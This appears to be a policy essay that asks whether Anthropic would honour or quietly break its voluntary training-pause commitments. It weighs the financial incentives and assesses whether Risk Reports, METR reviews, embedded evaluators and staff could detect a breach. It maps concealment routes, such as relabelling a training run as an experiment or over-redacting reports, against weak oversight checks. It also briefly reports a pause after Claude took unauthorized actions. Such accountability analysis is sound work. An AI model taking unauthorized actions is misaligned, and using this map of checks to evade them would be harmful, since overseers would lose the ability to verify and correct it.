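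Customers evidently don't stop buying from a company because it has harmed other people, for example by polluting their river. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, since the market doesn't punish those wrongs.

### Whom a broken pause commitment would wrong

If Anthropic trained a model too early and it helped someone build a weapon, most of the victims would have no dealings with the company. Breaking a pause commitment resembles pollution in that respect, and the research suggests that most customers would keep buying. But a company that breaks a voluntary policy can probably expect much smaller legal costs than a polluter, which faces fines and cleanup bills.

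A quiet breach also involves deception, which makes it more like fraud. Fraud is expensive because a company's trading partners expect it to treat them badly too, and they leave or demand better terms. The money-laundering cases show that breaking rules doesn't always alarm customers this way, but regulators punished those banks for failing to comply, not for telling the public something false. None of these studies isolates companies that lied about a voluntary safety promise.

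The share sale in November makes the comparison with fraud somewhat stronger, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and companies that mislead investors suffer heavily. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 such companies. Lost reputation accounted for 66.6 percent of the fall in their value, more than 7.5 times as much as expected legal penalties. Most of the rest was value the shares had only because investors had been misled.

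Those companies had made themselves look more profitable than they were. Anthropic would be hiding a risk, and the breach might even increase its profits by bringing a better model to market sooner. Nolan reported that Anthropic's S-1 warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would find it hard to claim they had thought the business was safe, but they could fairly complain if Anthropic had told investors it was pausing when it wasn't. The loss would probably be largest if the false statement appeared in a financial filing.

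Shareholders would bear most of the loss from a fall in the share price. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale and a private sale alongside it. Later trading between investors does not change that sum.

The people most exposed to a broken pause commitment are third parties rather than Anthropic's customers, so the best guess is that Anthropic would lose a modest amount of business. There is a small chance that customers would treat the lie as fraud, which would make the loss much larger.

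### Two worked cases

Anthropic takes in about $17 billion a quarter, or about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If a six-week delay loses 10 percent of that, the cost of the halt, H, is about $0.78 billion. Suppose discovery of a breach would cost the company 2 percent of its revenue for two years. At $68 billion a year, that loss, L, is about $2.72 billion. The break-even chance of discovery is H/L, or about 0.29. Above that, a breach has a higher expected cost than the halt.

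The 2 percent combines the middle estimate for lost customers, 1.5 percent, with an allowance for higher pay and other losses. Two years is a guess at how long buyers would remember the breach.

In this case, fear for its reputation could deter Anthropic from secretly breaking the commitment if the company thought discovery was reasonably likely. The relevant figure is the chance that outsiders ever discover the breach. If that chance were 7 percent each year, the cumulative chance would pass 29 percent within five years.

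On average, a breach would cost about $0.6 billion more than the delay if the chance of discovery were 50 percent, and about $0.5 billion less if it were 10 percent. Either amount is roughly three days' sales, so little money is at stake. The test also uses averages, and a cautious board might refuse to risk a scandal for so small a saving even if the odds favored it.

Anthropic takes in about $34 billion in six months. If a six-month halt loses 30 percent of that, H is $10.2 billion, toward the low end of the earlier estimate for stopping frontier training for that long. With the same L of $2.72 billion, a breach would cost about $7.5 billion less than the halt, even if everyone were certain to find out.

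Halting would be cheaper only if discovery of a breach cost Anthropic more than 7.5 percent of its revenue for two years. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, the loss would have to exceed 15 percent. Nothing in 2026 suggests that customers would react so strongly to a broken promise to pause. Even for a government blacklisting, the low end of the forecast that Anthropic's finance chief gave in court was about a tenth of one year's revenue.

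### Which assumptions matter most

The break-even chance depends heavily on how many customers would leave. This table shows the same two halts and changes only the loss if outsiders discover the breach.

| Revenue lost after discovery | L | Break-even chance, six-week delay | Break-even chance, six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent for one year | $0.07 billion | None: a breach is always cheaper | None: a breach is always cheaper |
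| 1.5 percent for one year | $1.0 billion | 0.77 | None: a breach is always cheaper |
| 2 percent for two years | $2.7 billion | 0.29 | None: a breach is always cheaper |
| 10 percent for one year | $6.8 billion | 0.12 | None: a breach is always cheaper |
| 10 percent for two years | $13.6 billion | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Whether a breach would cost less than the six-week delay depends heavily on how customers would react. If they barely noticed, a breach would be cheaper whatever the odds of discovery, but if a tenth of the business left for two years, even a 6 percent chance of discovery would make it more expensive than the delay. A breach is cheaper than the six-month halt in every row except the last, where it is still cheaper unless discovery is very likely.

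The cost of the halt matters almost as much. If the six-week halt reduced sales by 5 percent, the break-even chance would fall from 0.29 to 0.14. If it delayed several models and reduced sales by 30 percent, the break-even chance would rise to 0.87.

Growth makes a short breach less attractive, because discovery would cost Anthropic a share of larger future sales. If quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, a 2 percent loss over two years would be about $6.6 billion. The break-even chance for the six-week delay would then be about 0.12. Growth doesn't make the six-month promise financially worth keeping, because a halt would interrupt that growth and so cost more too.

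If a breach were discovered, pressure from the government or its own staff might also force Anthropic to halt after all. The company would then bear the cost of both the scandal and the halt, so a breach would be cheaper only when p × (L + H) is less than H. This lowers the break-even chance of discovery to 0.22 for the six-week delay. For the six-month halt, a breach was cheaper even if discovery was certain, but now it is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 0.79. The threat of a forced halt deters a breach only if discovery would come early, because a halt after the new model is on sale can't undo the advantage Anthropic gained by going ahead.

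Other assumptions matter less. If Anthropic discounted future money by 10 percent a year and the breach took two years to come out, the break-even chance for the six-week delay would rise only from 0.29 to about 0.35. Profit margins mostly cancel out, since H and L are both measured in lost sales.

Share prices offer a rough check on L. Press reports before the share sale put Anthropic's possible value at $2 trillion. If it lost 2.31 percent of that, as the British companies that harmed customers or investors did, the loss would be about $46 billion. But in the main regression by Armour and colleagues, a company ten times larger lost about 0.9 percentage points less, although this effect did not hold in every test. Anthropic would be some fifty times larger than the average company in their sample, so by that estimate it would lose about 0.75 percent, or $15 billion.

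That is still several times $2.72 billion, because a share price reflects all future years, not just the next two. The estimate extends the British data far beyond the companies they describe, and a halt might also reduce profits for many years. But the figure applies only if investors think Anthropic has wronged people who trade with it. If they think it has wronged third parties instead, the same research predicts a loss of about zero. The size of the loss therefore depends more on whom investors think Anthropic has wronged than on any detail of the arithmetic.

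### Announcing the change instead

Besides halting or cheating, Anthropic can announce that the commitment no longer applies, as it did in February. It would certainly lose something by withdrawing openly, since everybody would find out, but the loss may be very small. No well-known customer publicly left over the February change.

Suppose W is 0.1 percent of a year's revenue, or about $70 million, which matches the low estimate for a quiet breach. Withdrawing would then cost less than a tenth as much as the six-week delay. It would also cost less than a quiet breach unless the chance of discovery was below 2.5 percent. If W were five times as large, withdrawing would still cost less than the delay, and a quiet breach would cost less than withdrawing only if the chance of discovery was below about 12.5 percent.

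On these figures, a company that cared only about money would rarely cheat on a commitment, because it could withdraw the commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. Anthropic can do that the day a commitment starts to bind, so concern for its reputation would not make it give up more than withdrawing would cost. A delay that loses 10 percent of sales costs the company nearly $19 million a day. If reputation were its only reason to pause, withdrawing would become cheaper than continuing the delay after about four days.

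A second withdrawal might harm Anthropic more than the first, which came before Anthropic had given up anything to keep the old promise. thezvi thought it was better to withdraw early and officially, especially compared with quietly changing the policy right before a release. Anthropic would look much worse if it deleted Appendix A because it had just become hard to keep than if it explained a change months ahead.

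Repeated breaches could also increase the damage to Anthropic. Ruben Bloom, whom thezvi quotes, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI. After that assurance failed, he said, people pointed to the RSP, and then Anthropic dropped the RSP's main promise as well. Someone who has watched this happen twice will either be angrier the third time or have already stopped believing the company. If people have stopped believing it, Anthropic loses less by withdrawing later promises, which should worry anyone relying on those that remain.

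Anthropic could still prefer a secret breach when an announcement would reveal too much. If it withdrew the duty that applies when it is in the lead, it might have to explain why the duty had begun to matter, and rivals could learn how capable its new model was. Announcing that it no longer intended to wait for better security might attract thieves. In a joint slowdown, an open withdrawal would also free the other companies to resume, and Anthropic would lose the advantage it had hoped to gain by going ahead. A secret breach would preserve that advantage for as long as it stayed secret.

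The money figure for W leaves out the influence Anthropic loses by withdrawing, a loss that need not reduce sales. thezvi reads the company's own account of its history as suggesting that its softly binding commitments were very good for safety and for getting policies adopted, because it treated breaking them as a serious matter.

### What the money test leaves out

The largest omission is harm to the public. Suppose that breaking a pause commitment raised the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $10 billion, about as much as the six-month halt would cost Anthropic. Both numbers are illustrative, but they show how a tiny added risk could outweigh all the costs to the company itself. Anthropic would pay little of this unless the catastrophe happened, and perhaps not much even then, because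 no company could compensate the victims of damage on that scale.

The objection Anthropic would raise, that its rivals may be about to build equally dangerous models anyway, is weak in the two situations where Appendix A requires a delay.

The test also leaves out the values of the people who decide. Klein and Leffler deliberately assumed that managers try to maximize wealth and "place no value on honesty per se". Real managers may feel bound by their word or afraid of what they are building. Any monetary value they place on keeping the promise should be added to the cost of a breach. In the six-month case, that value would have to be at least $7.5 billion for them to prefer a halt if discovery were certain, and closer to the full $10.2 billion if discovery were less likely.

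There is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up money for their principles. They accepted the loss of defense business to keep their limits on how the military used Claude, and in November they delayed a training run when no outside rule required it. But after reading the S-1 in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. He wrote that, except for embedded evaluators, it wanted the whole industry to move together. He reached this conclusion about a month before Anthropic announced the delay.

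Predictions about security went wrong in a similar way. In April, thezvi read Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, as saying that Anthropic shouldn't slow down just because it couldn't prevent the theft of its models' weights. By November, Anthropic was delaying pretraining, mainly to protect the weights better. Karnofsky may have changed his mind, or other people may have made the decision. An outsider who predicted Anthropic's behavior from its staff's writing would have expected less restraint than the company showed.

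Strong values can also make a breach more likely. AI researcher davidad, quoted by thezvi, responded to the February change by arguing that racing was now the right move for most people alive today as well as for profit. Someone at Anthropic who believed the world was safer with the company in the lead could break a promise with a clear conscience, and would probably find the secrecy easier to justify than someone motivated only by money.

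### Founder control

Investors can't force Anthropic to choose whichever option costs least, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on all matters put to stockholders generally. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share belongs to a company whose initial members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the five other co-founders. The share has no economic rights, so its voting power doesn't shrink if the founders sell their ordinary shares.

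The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the stronger formal position because it elects most of the board. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few limited matters. But Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees backed them, and he expected the founders to largely run the company as long as enough of them stayed. A founder who wanted to keep a promise the trustees thought too expensive, or drop one they thought essential, would therefore need the employees' support in an open dispute.

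Anthropic's corporate structure gives it more freedom to halt than most listed companies have. Its charter defines its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders could accept a $10 billion loss and keep their jobs, even if most other shareholders objected.

The founders' votes would also protect them if they broke a commitment. Public shareholders who learned of a breach could sell their shares or sue, but they couldn't outvote the founders to replace the directors. The founders might still suffer considerable personal losses, since they presumably own a lot of ordinary stock and, as Nolan noted, the S-1 lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

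Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He considers it a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. Anyone relying on a pause commitment over many years therefore has to judge the values of future trustees as well as those of the founders who made the promise.

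## How outsiders could notice a breach that was not announced

Most of the evidence of a secret breach would be in Anthropic's own records, such as logs of training runs and minutes of board meetings. Outsiders see parts of those records through published reports, reviewers and former staff, usually weeks or months later.

### What a quiet breach would look like

After the February rewrite, a critic asked an Anthropic employee what would count as a serious or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The employee replied that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions", and gave five examples of violations:

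- going ahead because rivals' models pose similar risks, without approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust
- breaking the commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead
- knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report
- redacting too much from the version that external reviewers see
- retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance

Outsiders couldn't confirm any of these breaches from public documents alone. Excessive redaction and retaliation are the most likely to become known, because a reviewer or an employee would experience them directly. Someone would need internal records or evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed at the time to prove the others.

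The simplest way to break a promise to pause would be to keep training and call it something else. Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining of its next model, so it could start a large run in December and call it an experiment or further training of an existing model. Other research continues during the delay, as Lifland pointed out, so some training in December would be legitimate. Anthropic is not known to have published a size above which a run would count as pretraining the next model.

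Anthropic could also decide that no model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Both duties to delay depend on that threshold. The test for faster progress is met only if the pace has doubled and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic could therefore measure a doubling and still conclude that no model had crossed the threshold, because it expected progress to level off.

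If Anthropic were already delaying because it was in the lead, it could decide that the lead was no longer significant and resume. It could also leave material out of a Risk Report, so that a model looked less capable than it was or its safeguards looked stronger. A wrong decision about the threshold or the lead could be an honest mistake, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from a deliberate breach.

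### Ten ways to check

| Check | What it could reveal | How late | Who controls the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Dangerous models in use, and changes to safeguards | Up to about seven months | Anthropic |
| 30-day rule for internal models | An internal model riskier than any Anthropic has publicly analyzed | 30 days after Anthropic decides that the rule applies | Anthropic |
| External review | Weak reasoning, or important omissions from a public report | Two to three months after the report, so far | Anthropic supplies the evidence, and the reviewer draws the conclusions |
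| Procedural review | Missed deadlines and approvals | A year or more | Anthropic, which commissions the review |
| Staff who see unredacted reports | Differences between the public and private versions | At any time, or never | Anthropic chooses who sees them, and employees decide whether to speak |
| Embedded evaluators | Training runs, internal use and decisions | Perhaps days for the evaluators, but months for the public | Anthropic grants the access and can require some redactions |
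| Policy redlines | Changes to the wording of a commitment | The same day, if anybody looks | Anthropic writes them, but anyone can compare versions |
| Securities filings | Total spending, and what Anthropic tells investors | Weeks or months | Anthropic, which can be liable for false statements |
| Release dates | A model that appears suspiciously early | Months | Anthropic chooses the date, and everyone can see it |
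| Outside estimates of computing use | Unusually large amounts of computing | Months, or never | Outside analysts, who work from incomplete data |

State laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents could also reveal a breach. Anthropic's internal channel for reporting noncompliance, which accepts anonymous reports, could do the same.

### Risk Reports and internal models

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models as of July 15. The policy allows up to 30 days between those two dates and up to six months between reports. If Anthropic had started using a dangerous model internally on July 16, it might not have had to mention the model in a regular report until mid-February 2027, seven months later.

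The 30-day rule can shorten that wait. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when staff begin using the model, so if the company took two months to decide, the public could wait three months for the analysis.

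Outsiders learn about some unreleased models from published reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one that the company calls only Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi guessed that it might be specialized for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release. Readers could learn that the model existed but not which product, if any, it would become. Sometimes they can match a label to a product later. In November, METR (2026) disclosed that "Model 3 Early", a label from one of its assessments, was an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

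The regular reports and the 30-day rule apply only to models in use, so Anthropic could run a secret pretraining job for months without having to mention it. Amodei has proposed a law that would close this gap by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model. An inspector could then compare the dated assessment with the company's public statements. Anthropic could adopt that rule voluntarily, but its current policy doesn't include it.

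Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block a model by itself, because staff are then more likely to write honestly and completely. That is plausible for ordinary risks, but after an unannounced breach, the people approving the report would have a reason to hide the breach, since disclosing it could cause a scandal.

Anthropic has used its risk reports to admit mistakes. In August it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company deserves credit for the admission, but the case also shows that a lapse can last for months before the public hears about it.

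### What outside reviewers have found

The nonprofit METR has done most of the published reviews. In October 2025 it examined an unredacted pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm a model might deliberately cause from inside the company, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR's judgment depended on assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm in a checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

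In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the first Risk Report's section on automated research, concluding that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly broad answer options, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still accepted the overall conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests. The review appeared more than two months after the report, but it showed that an outsider with enough access can catch an error as small as one miscounted survey answer.

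Two reviews of the August report followed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

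According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators.

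Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because its best estimate was below two and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the call was until METR published its review, 83 days after the report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest outside examination so far. According to Brinsa, between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic gave METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

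Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

These reviews found errors and omissions, but they were meant to assess risk and the pace of research, not whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to pause. In its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with thresholds in Anthropic's policies.

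The procedural review is the check designed to test compliance. Anthropic promises to commission one from a third party about once a year, but nobody is known to have completed one. The reviewer would assess whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound, and the policy doesn't require the company to publish the result.

Anthropic must arrange external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report. If Anthropic wrongly decided that no model had crossed the research threshold, it would therefore avoid both the duty to delay and the automatic duty to arrange a review.

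### Evaluators and employees inside the company

Embedded evaluators could notice a breach soonest. In September Amodei called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan for evaluators to observe models during training and verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

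METR's team was the first to receive employee-like access, which Anthropic announced on October 15. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If their access is as broad as Anthropic describes, they should be able to find out whether a large training run is under way.

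Telling the public would be harder, because proof of a broken training delay would consist largely of compute and training information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives these as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly.

The French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. In the autumn assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. If the embedded team has similar terms, it could probably announce that Anthropic had broken a commitment, even if it couldn't publish the proof.

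Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

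METR's later reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It had already criticized the company's evidence in May, and in November it published the awkward figure of 1.97. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But Gyges's point about authority still holds. An evaluator who can't work without Anthropic's permission has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, and six people can't watch everything that 5,300 employees and their AI agents do.

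Even so, embedded evaluators are much better placed to notice a breach than outside testers who receive a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late tests miss dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the point applies to pauses too, since someone who first sees a finished model can't easily tell when its training began.

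Employees could also expose a breach. Anthropic must show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of them, who could compare it with the public version. Before July 2026, it had to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

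A breach can be hard to keep secret if 200 people know about it. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one would do so is 87 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it is 18 percent. No one can know the true chance, and the decisions would not be fully independent because colleagues influence one another. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, but many employees own shares that would probably lose value in a scandal.

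Even people who see the full report may not know about a particular training run. The staff who run the computers would know, though they might believe an official explanation that the run was only an experiment. OpenAI's broken promise of computing power became public only after people left the company, about ten months after the pledge.

### Policy texts and securities filings

Anyone can compare two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but a published change can still go unnoticed. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a journalist complained that the company had dropped one of its 2023 commitments without announcing it. Anthropic had promised to define AI Safety Level 4, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time it reached Level 3. Opus 4 was the first model released with Level 3 protections, and Anthropic had not defined those tests.

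Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its version history. The promise's removal wasn't listed on the main history page, but it was visible in a redline, which marks changes to the text. The journalist added a clarification to the article. The change had taken effect on March 31, more than seven weeks before the complaint. Anthropic had disclosed the change, so this was not a quiet breach, but few people seem to have noticed. The changelog in version 3.4 now describes it plainly.

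Redlines show only changes to the text, so they can't reveal a breach that leaves the text as it was. They are more useful for spotting changes that would make a later breach easier to hide. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must see unredacted reports and allowed reports to be up to 30 days out of date, but in the same revision it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports.

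Securities filings contain less about safety, but misleading investors can have legal consequences, so Anthropic has a strong reason to word them carefully. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, a more pointed warning than the public had received in August. The S-1 warning appeared a few days before METR's assessment, so investors and careful readers of safety reports would have learned the news at about the same time.

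Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, due around the end of March 2027, should show how much Anthropic spent on research and computing in 2026, but probably not what it spent on any single training run. Its take-or-pay contracts could keep total spending high even during a real delay.

### Release dates and computing power

Release dates are public, but they are a poor guide to when a company trained its models. Brinsa pointed out that a company can already be using a new model to help build its successor while the latest public model is from the previous generation. In its assessment, METR used a more informative date, the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, but that date isn't normally public.

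Findings can take weeks to become public even when outsiders test a model before its release. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. Anthropic was able to edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

Outside estimates of computing use depend less on Anthropic's reports, but they are rough. One puts the training of Claude Mythos at around 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. It was a guess based on the company's overall supply of computing power, and the person who made it couldn't find reliable figures for recent models.

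Finishing a run of that size in six weeks would take about 690,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip could manage in 2023. Anthropic would need fewer if it used newer chips. The buildings and power supply for so many chips would be hard to hide.

To notice a breach, outsiders would have to know what Anthropic's chips were doing. Satellite pictures and electricity records might look much the same in a real pause as in a breach, because Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Amazon and Google supply much of the hardware and might be able to tell the difference, but as shareholders they have little reason to publicize a breach.

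### Breaches that nobody could prove

Outsiders can prove some breaches if they get the right document, such as one that shows whether the board approved a report or when a training run started. But the duties to delay in Appendix A depend on what Anthropic concludes about its own models and its competitors. To prove a breach of those duties, a document would also have to show that the company didn't believe its stated conclusion.

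Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

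Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it might cross it imminently. METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. If people with so much information can honestly disagree, an outsider could hardly prove that Anthropic was lying when it said it had not yet crossed the threshold.

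A claim about Anthropic's lead would be even harder to test. Public rankings mostly compare released models, but the relevant models might be secret projects at OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could cite a rumor about a rival's progress, and the rival probably wouldn't publish the facts needed to refute it.

The best evidence outsiders are likely to find is a contradiction. If Anthropic told investors that its unreleased models were far ahead of its competitors', and in the same month decided that it had no significant lead, outsiders could ask it to explain. An internal message in which executives agreed to call the lead insignificant so that they could resume training would be much stronger evidence, but only an employee, a court or an evaluator would be likely to find it.

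Anthropic could make disputes easier to settle by recording its reasons when it makes each decision and letting an evaluator see them immediately. The evaluator might still disagree with the company's judgment, but Anthropic couldn't invent a better explanation later.

### Checking the November delay

The six-week delay is easier to check than Appendix A because it concerns a dated event, the start of pretraining in January instead of November. By early 2027, a reader could look for the signs in this table.

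| Sign | Likely timing | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators say they checked training records and found no large pretraining run before January | From January | Strong confirmation |
| Anthropic gives the actual start date and the standard it had to meet first | From January | Weak confirmation, but specific enough for someone to contradict later |
| The next Risk Report describes better protection for model weights | By mid-February | Confirms that the security work happened, but not that training waited |
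| Anthropic releases a new model | January or February | Ambiguous, because it could have finished pretraining that model before November |
| Electricity use or research spending stays high | January to March | Ambiguous, because the computers could be doing other work |
| Nobody leaks anything | Any time | Ambiguous, because few people may know the details |
| Evaluators or several employees describe a large run in December | Any time | Strong evidence of a breach, if the run was for the next model |

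The evaluators' statement would be stronger evidence than all the other favorable signs together. To be convincing, the evaluators would have to specify which computers they checked, what dates they covered and how large a run they would have noticed. Their finding no evidence of a breach would mean little if they had seen only the records Anthropic selected. No evaluator is known to have publicly confirmed the delay by early December.

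Even with a perfect record of December's training, an evaluator could tell only whether Anthropic waited, not whether the delay interrupted any planned work. The company didn't publish its original schedule, so the evaluator would also need planning documents from before the decision, such as a reservation of computing time for November that Anthropic later moved.

A start after January would also be ambiguous, since Anthropic could have extended the delay because its safeguards weren't ready, as Amodei said it might, or run into ordinary technical trouble.

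Anthropic gave more detail about a pause earlier in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. That account also came from Anthropic's blog, so outsiders again had to rely on the company. But an evaluator can more easily check whether a team met a written criterion than whether Anthropic is satisfied. Publishing similar criteria for the January start, even in general terms, would make the present delay easier to verify.

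### The combined chance of discovery

A company shouldn't feel safe just because each check is unreliable, since several weak checks together can be likely to expose a breach. If five independent checks each have a 20 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 percent. The 20 percent is only an assumption.

In practice the chance of detection would be lower, because most of the checks rely on information from Anthropic. If managers labeled a forbidden training run as an experiment, that label could mislead the people who write the Risk Report, the external reviewer, the embedded evaluators and the employees who read the full report, and so make all four checks fail at once.

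Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's records are misleading enough to defeat all five checks, and that otherwise each check independently has a 40 percent chance of success. Each check still succeeds 20 percent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>), or about 46 percent. If the five checks always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 20 percent.

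For the six-week delay, the central estimate of the break-even chance of discovery was 29 percent. At a 46 percent chance, Anthropic would expect to lose more by cheating than by waiting, while at 20 percent it would expect to lose less. Whoever noticed a breach would also have to convince the public. If outsiders could prove only half of the breaches they noticed, the 46 percent would fall to 23 percent, and Anthropic would again expect to lose less by cheating.

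Another reviewer who relied on the same records would add little. In the example with a 46 percent chance, a sixth check of that kind would raise the chance only to 48 percent. A sixth check with the same 20 percent chance of success but its own source of information, such as usage data directly from Anthropic's chip suppliers, would raise it to 57 percent.
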